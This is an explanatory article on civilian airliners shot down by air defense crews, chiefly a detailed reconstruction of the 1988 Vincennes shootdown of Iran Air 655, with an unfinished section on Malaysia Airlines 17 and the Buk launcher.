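# Civilian airliners shot down by air defense crews expecting attack

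## How an air defense crew decides whether to fire on an aircraft

Air defense crews look for aircraft and missiles that may be about to attack and try to destroy them before they can. They work at radar displays in warships, command posts and armored vehicles. They can rarely see the aircraft itself, and much of what their radars pick up is harmless. A crew can raise a false alarm by treating a harmless aircraft as an attacker, or make a miss by treating an attacker as harmless, which may get the crew killed.

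Four scheduled passenger flights are the best-known victims of false alarms or apparent false alarms. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes fired two SM-2 missiles at Iran Air 655 near the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. On 17 July 2014 a Buk missile brought down Malaysia Airlines 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298. On 8 January 2020 an Iranian crew fired two missiles from a Tor launcher at Ukraine International 752, which had left Tehran minutes earlier, and killed 176 people. On 25 December 2024 Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 came under fire near Grozny, apparently from a Russian Pantsir-S, and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 on board.

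The 2024 case is the least settled. Preliminary findings name the Pantsir-S, according to Report's *Kazakhstan completes AZAL plane expert reviews, finalizing technical findings* (2026). Kazakhstan's interim report of December 2025 was more cautious, stating that the cause was "presumably" a warhead but not identifying its origin, according to TRT World's *Kazakhstan interim report cites possible warhead impact in AZAL plane crash* (2025). In March 2026 the final conclusions were still some months away, according to The Astana Times' *AZAL Plane Crash Investigation Near Aktau Enters Final Stage* (2026).

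The Vincennes case suggests that errors like these might become rarer if machines did more of the work. The ship's computer had the airliner's correct altitude and transponder code while people aboard reported wrong ones, and the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) concluded that the captain might not have fired had he relied on the computer's data alone. The Patriot missile batteries of 2003 suggest the opposite, since their software mistook allied aircraft for enemy missiles. Another possibility is that hurried people and machines fail in much the same way. Judging whether more automation would help requires knowing what the work consists of and which parts a machine already does.

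### From radar echo to missile

US practice is the best documented. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the US armed forces' shared manual on air defense, sets out the steps and who has authority over each. (A 2023 edition has replaced it, according to the US Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*.) The Vincennes investigation shows how one ship's crew divided those steps. Crews elsewhere face the same steps, though a few people in a single vehicle may handle all of them in a short-range launcher.

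The crew first detects an object by radar. The radar sends out pulses, and an echo gives the range and bearing of whatever reflected them, and often the height. The crew then has a contact, an object that has been detected but not yet identified. An echo can contain so little information that radar operators on the Vincennes could not tell a large aircraft from a small one.

To track an aircraft, software or an operator links a series of radar echoes as one moving object and gives it a number, course, speed and altitude. Ships and batteries share their tracks over data links, and the combined display is called the air picture. The track number can matter a great deal. Two ships may hold the same aircraft under two numbers until the software merges them, and the discarded number can then go to a different aircraft. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a short history for the US Navy, argues that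 the captain of the Vincennes asked about the airliner by its old number and got an answer about another plane.

The crew then judges whether the contact is friendly, civilian, hostile or unknown. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish two methods of identification. Positive identification uses physical evidence such as a transponder reply, a recognizable radar emission or a pilot's visual sighting. Procedural identification uses the aircraft's behavior. Crews treat an aircraft that keeps to the agreed routes, heights and times as friendly, and may treat one that breaks the rules as hostile if nothing else identifies it. They often work through a decision tree to reach a label, and can assign the first label very early. On the Vincennes, an operator following a standing instruction marked the airliner "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast, before anyone had examined it closely.

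Threat assessment is a separate judgment from identification, although crews in a hurry may merge the two. The crew judges what the contact could do and how soon, based on its range, its closing speed and the reach of the weapons it might carry. An unknown aircraft closing fast may be far more dangerous than a hostile one flying away. In 1988 US crews had to consider Iranian Maverick missiles, which an aircraft could launch from as far as 13 nautical miles away. On the Vincennes, an officer seated beside the captain summarized the operators' reports aloud. This summary was most of the information the captain had about the aircraft, because his own display stayed on the gunboats he was fighting.

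The rules of engagement state when a crew may fire and whose permission it needs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish between the authority to label a contact, to prepare to engage it, and to fire. Under centralized control, the normal arrangement for engaging aircraft, a unit must ask a higher headquarters for permission before each shot. Under decentralized control, the unit proceeds without asking, and headquarters steps in only in exceptional cases. A unit that has lost all communications operates "autonomously", which here refers to a crew acting on its own, not a machine.

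The label can also determine who decides whether to fire. In the manual's example, a sector commander or someone higher decides for enemy aircraft, but the lowest level of short-range fire unit decides for cruise missiles and drones, because there is no time to ask a higher commander. It seems to follow that a crew that mistakes an airliner for a cruise missile may fire without the higher approval it would have needed for an airplane.

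Another order, the weapons control status, sets what a crew must establish before it may fire. In standard US usage, a crew under "weapons hold" may fire only in self-defense or on a specific order, under "weapons tight" only at contacts it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at anything it has not identified as friendly. An unidentified airliner is fairly safe under weapons hold or weapons tight, but in serious danger under weapons free.

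Whatever other orders provide, a US commander keeps the right and the duty to act in self-defense against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. After an Iraqi aircraft struck the frigate Stark in May 1987, revised rules stated explicitly that captains in the Gulf did not have to wait for the first shot. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote in his endorsement of the US Department of Defense report that as long as the contact remained possibly hostile, the captain had to treat it as he would a fighter. On that reading, the rules required a reasonable belief that the aircraft was attacking, but did not require anyone to identify it before firing.

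The captain asked his superior, an admiral aboard another ship, who agreed to firing but told him to warn the aircraft first. The admiral had no usable live data link and could not check what he heard, so his approval added no evidence to support the decision.

The crew then launches the missile. On the Vincennes, one operator asked for spoken confirmation of the order and pressed a "firing authorize" button, and the captain turned a key. The key is a simple interlock, a device that prevents firing until a stated condition holds. These checks establish that someone meant to fire, but they do not help identify the target.

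Once fired, a missile is guided to the contact that the crew selected. An SM-2 steers by data from the ship for most of its flight, then homes on radar energy that the ship bounces off the target. The Buk missile homes in a similar way, while Tor and Pantsir vehicles steer theirs by radio command. A crew that realizes its mistake can in principle spoil the shot by cutting off the radar beam or the commands, but it has very little time. Iran Air 655 covered about two nautical miles between launch and impact, which takes less than 20 seconds at 385 knots. The whole sequence, from first detection to impact, took seven minutes and eight seconds.

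### What each piece of evidence can show

Most of the difficulty sits in identification, and the evidence for it is weaker than an outsider might expect.

An air defense crew can try to identify an aircraft by its transponder, a device that answers a radar's query with a code. Both civil and military aircraft send Mode III replies, and a companion reply, Mode C, gives the altitude. Only military aircraft send Mode II replies. The military use of these queries and replies is called identification friend or foe, or IFF. Its newer modes encrypt the exchange so that an enemy should not be able to fake a valid reply, which makes a valid encrypted reply strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly.

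An aircraft's failure to answer a military query does not help a crew tell an airliner from an attacker, which is what a crew worried about airliners needs to do. A friendly aircraft may fail to answer because its transponder is broken, switched off or set to the wrong code. An enemy will not answer, and neither will an airliner, because it does not carry the equipment; Airbus, for instance, had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II. Suppose that 95 of 100 friendly aircraft reply, and that no airliner or attacker does. Silence then makes a friendly aircraft twenty times less likely relative to either of the others, but does not change the odds between airliner and attacker.

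Replies can also mislead. A Mode III code does not prove that an aircraft is civil. US Department of Defense investigators noted that Iranian military aircraft used Modes I, II and III and sometimes flew along commercial routes. On 18 April 1988, Iranian fighters that threatened US ships gave no reply in any mode. A Mode II reply points to a military aircraft only if the operator matches it to the right contact, and the one the Vincennes picked up probably came from a plane parked on the ground.

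Speed distinguishes an airliner from a missile or a helicopter better than from a fighter. The type of Airbus used for Iran Air 655 normally climbed at 350 to 370 knots and cruised at 450 to 460. Iranian F-14 fighters patrolled at 350 to 400 knots and reached 500 to 550 when intercepting other aircraft, so a contact at 380 knots could be either an airliner or a fighter.

Altitude is more useful, and the investigators ranked it among the best signs of harmless intent. They thought a ship's crew would probably not consider an aircraft above 25,000 feet a threat. But every airliner flies lower than that near airports, and a crew guarding a coast or a city will encounter many airliners at those heights. Changes in altitude also help, because a descent toward a ship looks like an attack run, while a steady climb looks like a departure. Crowe agreed that a change in altitude could be significant,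 but pointed out that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked.

Heading matters because an attacker has to approach its target. But an airliner also approaches a ship when its route passes overhead, and in 1988 eighteen commercial routes covered at least half of the Gulf's navigable water. Flying inside an air corridor is only mild evidence that a flight is civil, because an attacker can do the same. Flying off the corridor's center line is even weaker evidence of an attack, because corridors can be wide. Iran Air 655 was between three and four miles off the center line of a corridor 20 nautical miles wide. Schedules help only when flights keep to them and the crew can find the right entry. Iran Air 655 left 27 minutes late, and in one week that July at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single control center in Oman. The investigators doubted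 that individual ships could keep accurate track of such traffic.

A crew that challenges an aircraft by radio learns a good deal if the pilot turns away, but very little if he stays silent, since he may be tuned to air traffic control, busy with the climb, or unaware that the message is for him. US warnings at the time addressed an "unknown aircraft" by its course and speed, and US Department of Defense investigators called them ambiguous for that reason. Obeying a challenge could also be dangerous. In June 1988 a British Airways flight near Dubai made the turn that a US frigate demanded and nearly collided with another airliner. Crews also had little experience of how airliners respond, since only two of the 150 challenges that US ships issued in the month before the shootdown went to commercial aircraft.

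A crew can identify a fighter by its radar's recognizable signal, but an F-14 can fly with its radar off, so the absence of a signal is only weak evidence that a contact is not a fighter. By Cox's account, the commander of the frigate Sides, some 18 miles away, pointed a missile radar at the contact. A military pilot would probably have reacted, because military aircraft carry a warning receiver and airliners normally do not. The contact did not react. From this, the lack of radar emissions and the steady climb, the commander judged that it was an airliner. The official timeline records a narrower judgment, that the contact posed no threat to his own ship.

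The investigators considered visual identification the only positive way to tell a commercial aircraft from a potentially hostile one, and it requires a fighter in the right place at the right moment. Without one, a crew has to add up weak indications, and it can easily count the same fact several times. An airliner that has just left a joint civil and military airfield for a city beyond the ship will be low, gaining speed, headed roughly toward the ship and coming from a military base. All four follow from where it took off and where it was going, though they look like separate grounds for suspicion.

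### Four degrees of automation

Machines already take part in every one of these steps, so "automated" and "manual" are poor categories. How much a person must still do before the missile is fired matters more.

At the lowest degree of automation, the machine finds contacts, tracks them and shows their data, while people identify the contacts and decide whether to fire. Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes, worked roughly this way on the day of the shootdown. Crowe stressed that nobody had advertised it as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked. At the second degree, the machine recommends by labeling a contact hostile, ranking it or proposing a shot, but nothing happens until a person acts. At the third, the machine fires unless somebody stops it. At the fourth, it fires on its own and no person can intervene in time.

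A single ship can use several degrees of automation at once. The Vincennes also carried two close-in guns, radar-directed weapons that can find and shoot at incoming missiles without an operator. One was out of order. The other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on, so a person controlled whether this fourth-degree weapon could fire. The degree of automation can also differ between steps. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that Aegis ships and Patriot batteries can assign identifications automatically, with "no man in the loop", while a person still decides whether to fire. They say automatic identification can reduce the crew's workload and speed up identification when the sky is crowded, but warn that it can also lead to attacks on friendly or civilian aircraft, or protect an enemy by mistake.

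The phrase "a human decided" can describe very different situations. One operator may study the altitude, transponder replies and flight schedule and conclude that a contact is hostile. Another may press a button because the screen shows a hostile symbol and ten seconds remain. A third may have the chance to press a stop button and not do so. The captain of the Vincennes turned the key himself, relying on what others told him their screens showed.

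## Iran Air 655, 1988: accurate radar data and a mistaken crew

Captain Will Rogers, who turned the firing key on the Vincennes, had been fighting Iranian gunboats for about four minutes when Iran Air 655 took off. The ship recorded its radar data and many of its operators' button presses, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Department of Defense investigation, could compare the computer's data at each moment with what the crew remembered seeing. He found two main errors. The crew came to believe that the aircraft had sent a military transponder reply and then, in the last half minute, that it was descending as it approached.

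### The gun battle

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and both attacked merchant ships in the Gulf. American warships had escorted Kuwaiti tankers there since 1987, and on 18 April 1988 US forces sank or badly damaged three Iranian vessels. Iranian F-4 fighters took off from Bandar Abbas during that fight, so the crew of the Vincennes had a recent example of aircraft joining a battle at sea. On 25 June Iran moved at least one F-14 to the same airfield, and F-14s flew patrols from there every day up to 2 July. Intelligence messages warned US crews to expect retaliation for recent Iraqi successes, and possibly an unusual attack over the 4 July weekend.

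The Vincennes had never been in combat. The Navy had sent it to the Gulf on five days' notice, and it had missed two exercises that ships normally completed before joining the force there. Fogarty still judged the crew adequately trained.

Early on 3 July the crew of the frigate Elmer Montgomery saw 13 Iranian gunboats near merchant ships. A helicopter crew from the Vincennes went to watch them and reported at 0615Z (Greenwich time, three and a half hours behind Bandar Abbas) that one group had fired on the helicopter. Rogers headed for the boats at high speed and took control of the Montgomery. When some of the boats turned toward his ships, he asked for permission to fire, and both ships opened fire at 0643Z. At 0650Z a round jammed in one of the cruiser's two main guns. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other gun, and books and loose equipment fell off the consoles in the darkened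 room where the crew worked at their displays.

### From takeoff to impact

The radar detected the airliner over the runway at 0647Z and picked up its civil code, 6760. A sailor looked for the flight in the airline timetable and found no match. Cox attributes this to the dark room, a time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's late departure. US ships had received the timetable only five days earlier. In the same few minutes, several men heard, or thought they heard, that an F-14 had taken off. They believed the report came from the team aboard that monitored Iranian signals. That team's operator denied making the report, but Fogarty thought it probably did come from the team.

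At 0648Z the crew challenged an Iranian P-3, a military patrol plane 64 miles to the west. The patrol plane's crew answered that they were on a search mission and would keep away. The first warning to the airliner came a minute later, and its pilots never answered.

American ships sent Flight 655 nine warnings, five of them on the military distress frequency. The task force told newly arrived ships in its briefing that commercial aircraft would not answer on that frequency. The other four warnings went out on the international distress frequency, three from the Vincennes and one from the frigate Sides. Two of the cruiser's operators also addressed the aircraft differently in the same minute, 0651Z. One warned an "Iranian fighter" on the military frequency, and the other told an "unidentified aircraft" on the international frequency that its identity was not known.

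By then the identification supervisor had announced over the internal voice circuit that the contact was an F-14, and another operator had put that label on a large screen. The officer beside Rogers told Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the task force, that an Iranian F-14 was approaching and that the crew intended to fire on it at 20 miles unless it turned away. One officer watched the altitude rise slowly past 8,000 feet, jumped up and told Rogers this might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

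Rogers held fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft and he wanted that confirmation. He let it come closer and ordered the crew to point a fire-control radar at it, but they had not managed to do so by the time he turned the firing key.

Meanwhile, two of his operators were struggling with the firing sequence. The missile operator pressed the button to request a guidance radar more than twenty times without effect, because the officer who had to authorize it had not completed his own steps. That officer kept pressing "engage" and "assign" while his console prompted him to select a weapon. He pressed the right button three seconds after Rogers had turned the key, and the missile operator then got a radar. The system required the steps to be done in order, which delayed the preparations somewhat.

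The recorded positions, which the US Department of Defense investigators took from the tapes, form a steady climb:

| Time (Z) | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | On the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0647 | 47 | 900 | Radar first reports the contact |
| 0648 | 44 | 2,500 | Crew challenges the P-3 to the west |
| 0650 | 34 | 6,160 | Supervisor announces an F-14 |
| 0651 | 29 | 7,000 | Rogers seeks the admiral's agreement to fire |
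| 0652 | 22 | 9,200 | Rogers holds fire as the contact nears and passes 20 miles |
| 0653 | 16 | 11,230 | Reports of falling altitude begin late in this minute |
| 0654:00 | 12 | 12,370 | Rogers turns the key five seconds later |
| 0654:22 | 10 | 12,950 | First missile leaves the ship |
| 0654:43 | 8 | 13,500 | First missile hits |

In that last minute the pilot made a routine report to Bandar Abbas that he was leaving 12,000 feet. An operator on the Vincennes was about to send another warning when he heard the missiles launch. At 0719Z the ship reported that it had shot down an F-14.

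### A transponder reply from the wrong place

The crew labeled the airliner an F-14 mainly because of a Mode II reply that it could not have sent. Fogarty's reconstruction of where the reply came from is fairly convincing, though he could not identify the aircraft that sent it.

The Vincennes had two ways of querying transponders. The main system automatically queried each aircraft within a set range for its civil and military codes once a minute and attached any reply to the right track. The identification supervisor could also query by hand with a separate unit, the remote control indicator, which picked up replies only from a chosen distance, a window called the range gate. When he selected the airliner on his display as it left Bandar Abbas, the gate opened over Bandar Abbas. The gate did not follow the airliner, so he had to move the gate himself to keep querying the same aircraft.

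The supervisor left the gate over the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner's symbol moved across his screen toward the ship. Any military aircraft parked at the airfield with its transponder on could answer, if the signal reached the ship. The curve of the earth would normally make that difficult, but that morning a layer of air near the surface was bending radio waves along the sea, so they traveled much farther than usual. The unit displayed a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s, and the supervisor announced an F-14.

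The main system, which automatically tied each reply to a track, recorded only the civil code from the airliner and never a Mode II reply. The error came from the manual method. The manual unit worked as designed, but it showed the supervisor a reply beside a contact that had not sent it, and he had to remember a setting to notice.

The tactical information coordinator, who helped manage the tracks, did query the aircraft again after the announcement and got only a civil reply. According to General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, the coordinator remained convinced that it was an F-14. Iranian fighters also used civil codes, so the reply did not rule one out. But the second query did not reproduce the only evidence for a fighter, and nobody withdrew the F-14 label.

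Some of the testimony is harder to explain. Two other operators remembered seeing the military code on their own displays, and several remembered the civil code as 6675 instead of 6760. Fogarty attributed the wrong civil codes to poor recall, but one of those operators said he had written both codes on his console shortly before the missiles hit. If so, he did not misremember the codes later, though he may have copied down what he had heard over the circuit.

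### A climb reported as a descent

Crowe called the altitude error the most puzzling of the mistakes. A text panel on each console gave the selected contact's altitude as a number but did not indicate whether it was rising or falling. To find out, an operator had to remember one reading and compare it with another a few seconds later. The four large screens in front of Rogers and his senior officers could show a contact's course, speed and label, but not its live altitude.

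Rogers received correct altitudes until 0653:45Z, when the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator began reporting that it was descending. He testified that he spoke in every gap on the voice circuit because he feared the senior officers would forget about the aircraft while they fought the boats. Toward the end he was yelling. Three other operators supported him, though Crowe doubted that they had reached the same conclusion independently.

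Fogarty put the first of these reports some 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, but the timing is uncertain. The coordinator remembered reporting a descent at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and again at nine. The recorded data show that the airliner was still almost 12 miles away when Rogers turned the key. If the coordinator remembered the distance exactly, his first false report came a few seconds after the order it supposedly influenced. Fogarty's order of events is still more likely, because the coordinator need only have misremembered the distance by a mile, and Rogers and the officer beside him both remembered hearing of a descent before the shot.

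Why the coordinator reported a falling altitude is still disputed. The Navy psychiatrist and physiologist whom Fogarty consulted suggested scenario fulfillment, meaning that he was convinced an F-14 was attacking and unconsciously made the data fit. Fogarty also considered a simpler mistake. The same panel showed altitude and distance, and the distance was falling. The coordinator may have swapped the two, or called out distances that others took for altitudes.

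Some of the crew's memories may come from after the missiles hit. Several men recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, and one said he had not been able to get the figure out of his mind. The airliner passed through 7,800 feet as it fell, about 33 seconds after the impact.

Rogers offered another explanation, a mix-up over track numbers, which Cox also accepts. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474. At 0648Z its computer replaced that number with 4131, which the Sides was using. Three minutes later a British warship transmitted 4474 as the number of a friendly aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. At 0652Z an operator on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds. The aircraft with that number was flying at 448 knots. The airliner never exceeded 385 knots before the missiles hit, yet two men later remembered its speed as 445 and 450, and the ship's report that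 evening gave 445.

Fogarty rejected a mix-up because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. That does not seem to rule one out, since the confusion would have required only that somebody ask about 4474. In *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Dotterway (1992) compared the speeds and altitudes the crew remembered with those on the tapes and sided with Rogers. She concluded that the crew had failed to tell two aircraft apart and that stress mattered less than the investigators thought. Her evidence also included interviews with Rogers, who had an obvious interest in the answer.

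The mix-up accounts well for the remembered speeds but less well for the coordinator's last reports. The ship's computer dropped 4474 again about forty seconds after that operator looked at it, and those reports began then or later. However, one operator remembered the descent starting earlier, between 25 and 20 miles out, when the other aircraft was still on the system. The tapes cannot settle the matter because they do not include what Rogers and his two senior officers called up on their own consoles.

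### Why nobody corrected the reports

The officer beside Rogers could have checked the altitude on the panel in front of him. He told the investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Rogers did not normally read his own panel either, because he thought his operators were better at it. He let his subordinates act unless he objected, which the Navy calls command by negation. This arrangement depends heavily on what subordinates tell the captain.

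Rogers had also rearranged the crew. Under the ship's original plan, an anti-air warfare coordinator ran the air defense from his own console and advised the captain. For the Gulf, Rogers moved his best air defense officer to the seat next to him, where the officer also had to talk to the admiral by radio about both the boats and the aircraft. A much less experienced officer took over the coordinator's console and kept pressing the wrong buttons. Crist thought Rogers could not have foreseen the consequences, but concluded that the change removed a double check on the operators' information. The medical officers thought the tactical information coordinator saw the new coordinator as a weak leader and took the lead himself.

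The voice circuit made matters worse. The Navy had reserved it for a few coordinators, but many other stations had joined it. The extra load degraded the sound, and the crew had to switch back and forth between two circuits. Operators knew the proper way to address one another but did not always use it. A report of "descending" could therefore reach everyone on the circuit without any particular person being responsible for confirming it.

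Dotterway describes this as a lack of negative feedback, a term from control theory for a signal that pushes a system back when it drifts. A thermostat supplies it by cutting the heat when a room gets too warm. On the Vincennes, the second transponder query, the officer who said "commercial" and the altitude panels could each have supplied it, but none of them changed what the senior officers believed.

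### The same contact seen from the Sides

The Sides received the same F-14 report by radio. Its crew had older equipment and was not in a gun battle. The aircraft was crossing in front of the ship instead of heading straight at it.

The testimony in the US Department of Defense report is more mixed than the usual account, in which a frigate correctly identified the airliner. One operator read an altitude of 7,000 feet and a civil code, and judged that this was an Iranian "Haj" flight, the crews' nickname for a regular airliner on that route. A second operator remembered the same judgment, and both said they had passed it to the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. Another man watched the aircraft climb to 9,000 or 10,000 feet, and another described growing excitement and shouting about a commercial aircraft.

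The captain, David Carlson, recalled deciding that the contact was no threat because of how far from his ship it would pass, what an F-14 could do against ships, the absence of radar emissions, and precedent. He then turned his attention to the P-3. Those reasons would have justified leaving the aircraft alone whether or not it was an airliner. Cox, however, writes that Carlson firmly judged it to be an airliner but kept this to himself because he assumed that the cruiser's radar gave Rogers a better picture.

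After the aircraft was labeled an F-14, Carlson saw the type's limited use against ships as a reason not to worry, while Rogers saw the missiles it might carry as a reason to fire. Iran had bought its F-14s for air combat, and Cox notes that there was no actual intelligence that they carried anti-ship missiles, only an assessment that they might. To use ordinary bombs, an F-14 would have had to come within about two miles of a ship.

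The Sides sent the last warning on the international frequency at 0653Z. It addressed the aircraft by its transponder code, which a pilot can compare with the setting in the cockpit. The recorded warnings from the Vincennes did not include the code. By then the airliner was about 15 miles from the cruiser, and Rogers had roughly half a minute left before he decided.

### Crowe's defense of the decision

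Fogarty's report went up the chain of command to Crist and then to Crowe, each of whom could approve or amend it in a covering letter called an endorsement. Crowe accepted that some of the information given to Rogers was wrong, but thought the errors had not changed the outcome.

Crowe considered the errors one at a time. Without the false F-14 report, the contact would have kept its first label, "unidentified assumed hostile", and the crew would probably have done nothing differently in the time left. The absence of a Mode II reply would have told Rogers little, because an attacker can send civil codes or none. The report of a descent might have confirmed a decision that Rogers was already forming, but was unlikely to have settled it. Crowe thought Rogers was trapped by problems he could neither control nor discount. He gave their number as six but listed seven, including the boats, the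 unanswered warnings, the short time and the aircraft's continued approach. He also concluded that Aegis had performed as designed, and that no computer could have changed the ship's distance from the airfield.

The argument has some merit. Even with correct altitudes, Rogers could not have been sure that the aircraft was an airliner, and he had little time to find out. If he believed an attacker could launch from 13 miles, waiting for certainty meant risking the lives of several hundred people on his own ships.

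But not all of Crowe's colleagues agreed with him. Crist wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal", and Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired on the computer's data alone. Rogers had already let the aircraft pass his own 20-mile limit because one piece of confirmation was missing, and he then heard that it was descending and speeding up. Since he had held fire for lack of evidence, it seems that a correct report of a steady climb might have influenced him.

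The F-14 label also influenced Admiral Less, who agreed to the engagement partly because the Vincennes had identified the aircraft as an F-14. Crowe considered how an unknown contact would have looked to Captain Rogers, but not to Less. Less might have asked another question or two if he had been told that an unidentified aircraft was climbing and sending a civil code.

The label that Crowe falls back on applied, under a standing instruction, to every aircraft coming out of Iran, airliners included, so it carried no information about this one. Crist, Crowe's subordinate, ordered that instruction corrected. Crowe may be right that the airliner would have been in much the same danger without the F-14 report, but that is partly because it was presumed hostile from takeoff, which Crist thought was a mistake.

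### Where the ship was, and why

The first item on Crowe's list was the battle with the boats. Whether Rogers could control that battle has long been disputed, because the Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters.

The fuller version of the US Department of Defense report states this in a single line, which the Pentagon removed from the version released in 1988. Crowe told reporters that the ship was in international waters but, according to Cox, later admitted publicly that this was wrong. Cox writes that the cruiser left international waters before it opened fire. If so, the cruiser also wrongly claimed to be in international waters in its warnings to the airliner.

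The rules of engagement allowed a ship that had come under attack to pursue the attacker into Iranian waters, as long as the attacker remained an imminent threat. Fogarty found that the gunboats had fired on the helicopter and were closing on the American ships, and he considered the engagement proper. Cox is more critical, writing that the boats were not attacking merchant ships at the time, that the burst fired ahead of the helicopter was probably a warning, and that Less approved the gunfire without knowing where the cruiser was. The two accounts also differ on how the ship came to be there. According to Fogarty, the commander of the destroyer squadron sent it north to investigate the boats. According to Cox, Rogers took it 50 miles off its station on his own initiative, the squadron commander countermanded him, and Rogers turned back toward the boats after the helicopter reported fire.

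Cox also reports that the ship was nicknamed "robo-cruiser", partly for its technology and partly because Rogers handled it aggressively. Some other officers, Cox says, thought he had got himself into trouble. A Navy camera team was aboard, and Cox describes cheering and shouting on the film.

None of this affects the transponder or the altitude, but it does affect how little time and attention Rogers had. An Aegis radar's long range provides early warning, which was one of the main reasons for having the ship in the Gulf. Rogers lost much of that advantage because he was close to an enemy airfield and in the middle of a gunfight, and if Cox's account is right, he was partly responsible for the loss.

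### Blame, changes to the displays and the settlement

Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the US Navy. He judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and that Iran shared the responsibility because it had let an airliner fly low over a battle. Crowe went further, assigning Iran the principal responsibility and calling the airliner's failure to monitor the distress frequency and answer "significantly negligent". Fogarty had been milder about the pilot, who was climbing out of an airport, was dealing with two air traffic control centers, and had received no word of the fighting from the control tower.

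Crist issued one administrative censure, to an officer whose name is omitted from the version of the report that the US Department of Defense released in 1988. According to that version, Crowe recommended canceling the censure, partly because the private letter it called for could hardly stay private, and the secretary of defense, Frank Carlucci, had it withdrawn. Rogers received the Legion of Merit at the end of his tour. Cox writes that Iranians still believe the shootdown was deliberate.

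Although Crowe held that Aegis had worked as designed, both he and Fogarty wanted the design changed. Fogarty asked the Navy to find a way to make the range gate follow the selected contact, which would have removed the cause of the false Mode II reply. He also asked for an option to show altitude on the large screens. Crowe suggested adding the word "ascending" or "descending". He and Carlucci, self-described amateurs, had visited a mock-up of the system in Virginia and thought a captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest without looking back and forth between displays. The Navy later paid for a good deal of research on such decision aids.

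Fogarty also recommended that training include missile exercises in which some of the approaching drones flew like airliners and sent civil codes, so that crews would practice holding fire as well as shooting. In the exercise the Vincennes held on its way to the Gulf, the crew had to pick out 17 attacking aircraft among other traffic. They relied mostly on encrypted military transponder replies, which would not have helped with Iran Air 655.

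Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989. The two governments settled in February 1996, when the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

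## Malaysia Airlines 17, 2014: a single launcher and an unidentified crew

The investigators of the Malaysia Airlines 17 shootdown have no recordings from the launcher and no testimony from the crew that fired, whereas the Vincennes investigators had both the ship's tapes and the crew's testimony. A great deal of evidence shows which weapon hit the airliner and where it came from, but almost none shows how the launcher's crew came to fire.

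The airliner, a Boeing 777 flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur, was crossing eastern Ukraine at 33,000 feet on 17 July 2014. Ukraine had left this airspace open above the fighting between its army and separatists of the self-declared Donetsk People's Republic (DPR). The missile hit at about 16:20 local time.

### One vehicle out of eleven

The Buk is a Soviet-designed missile system carried on tracked vehicles that normally work together. The Russian brigade that owned this launcher had three battalions with 11 Buk vehicles each, according to the Joint Investigation Team's *Transcript of press conference JIT MH17 on 8 February 2023* (2023). (The team, or JIT, was a criminal inquiry by the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine.) Each battalion had one command post vehicle, one vehicle with the search radar, six TELARs, which are launchers with their own radar, and three launchers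 without radar.

In normal use, the search radar scans the sky, and the command post crew choose a contact and assign it to a launcher. The TELAR's radar then only has to track that contact and illuminate it for the missile. After the crash, IHS Jane's, a publisher of military reference works, pointed out that a command post crew working this way would probably have a good idea of the local air traffic.

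A TELAR can also search for targets on its own. Its radar then covers only the sky in front of it, and the crew pick a contact from whatever appears there. *Buk Missile System Lethal, But Undiscriminating* (2014) describes this as a last-ditch mode, used by people with less training than those in the command vehicle. Presumably the designers wanted launchers to keep fighting after an enemy had destroyed the search radar. A lone launcher is still very dangerous. Kyiv Post's *Buk is powerful flawed weapon* gives it a range of about 32 kilometers and a maximum altitude of 22 kilometers, more than twice the height at which the airliner was flying.

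The crew lose much of their ability to identify a contact. Published descriptions of a TELAR's displays are secondhand, but some of what its operators can see follows from how radar works. The radar measures a contact's distance and its angle above the horizon, which together give its height. A contact 20 kilometers away and 30 degrees up is at 10 kilometers, or about 33,000 feet. The operators could probably have worked out the airliner's height fairly well.

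Speed is harder to judge from the display. *A detailed description of the BUK SA-11 which could have shot down MH17*, an unsigned web page and a weak source, states that the display gives only radial speed, which is how fast the contact is moving toward or away from the launcher. If so, an airliner flying at 480 knots at an angle of 60 degrees to the line of sight would show up as 240 knots, about the speed of a propeller-driven transport. A low reading could therefore come from a fast aircraft, though a high one would still rule out slow aircraft.

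The TELAR has its own IFF equipment, but a contact that did not reply could have been either a Ukrainian bomber or an airliner. The search radar has a fuller IFF set, which *Buk Missile System Lethal, But Undiscriminating* considered likely to meet current civilian standards. It can also try to recognize types of aircraft from their radar reflections. A TELAR crew working alone has less information than a full battery, though the sources differ on how much less. According to the article, a lone TELAR bypasses both features, while the unsigned web page credits it with a weaker form of aircraft recognition.

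The photographs and phone calls in the case trace a single TELAR to the launch field, and the JIT described no search radar or command vehicle accompanying it. That does not quite prove that the crew relied only on their own radar, since a TELAR can receive data from a command post and the DPR had spotters who watched for Ukrainian military aircraft. Prosecutors argued that one defendant, Oleg Pulatov, connected the DPR's intelligence branch to the crew, but the court called his alleged link to the spotters speculative at best.

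### Evidence for the missile and the field
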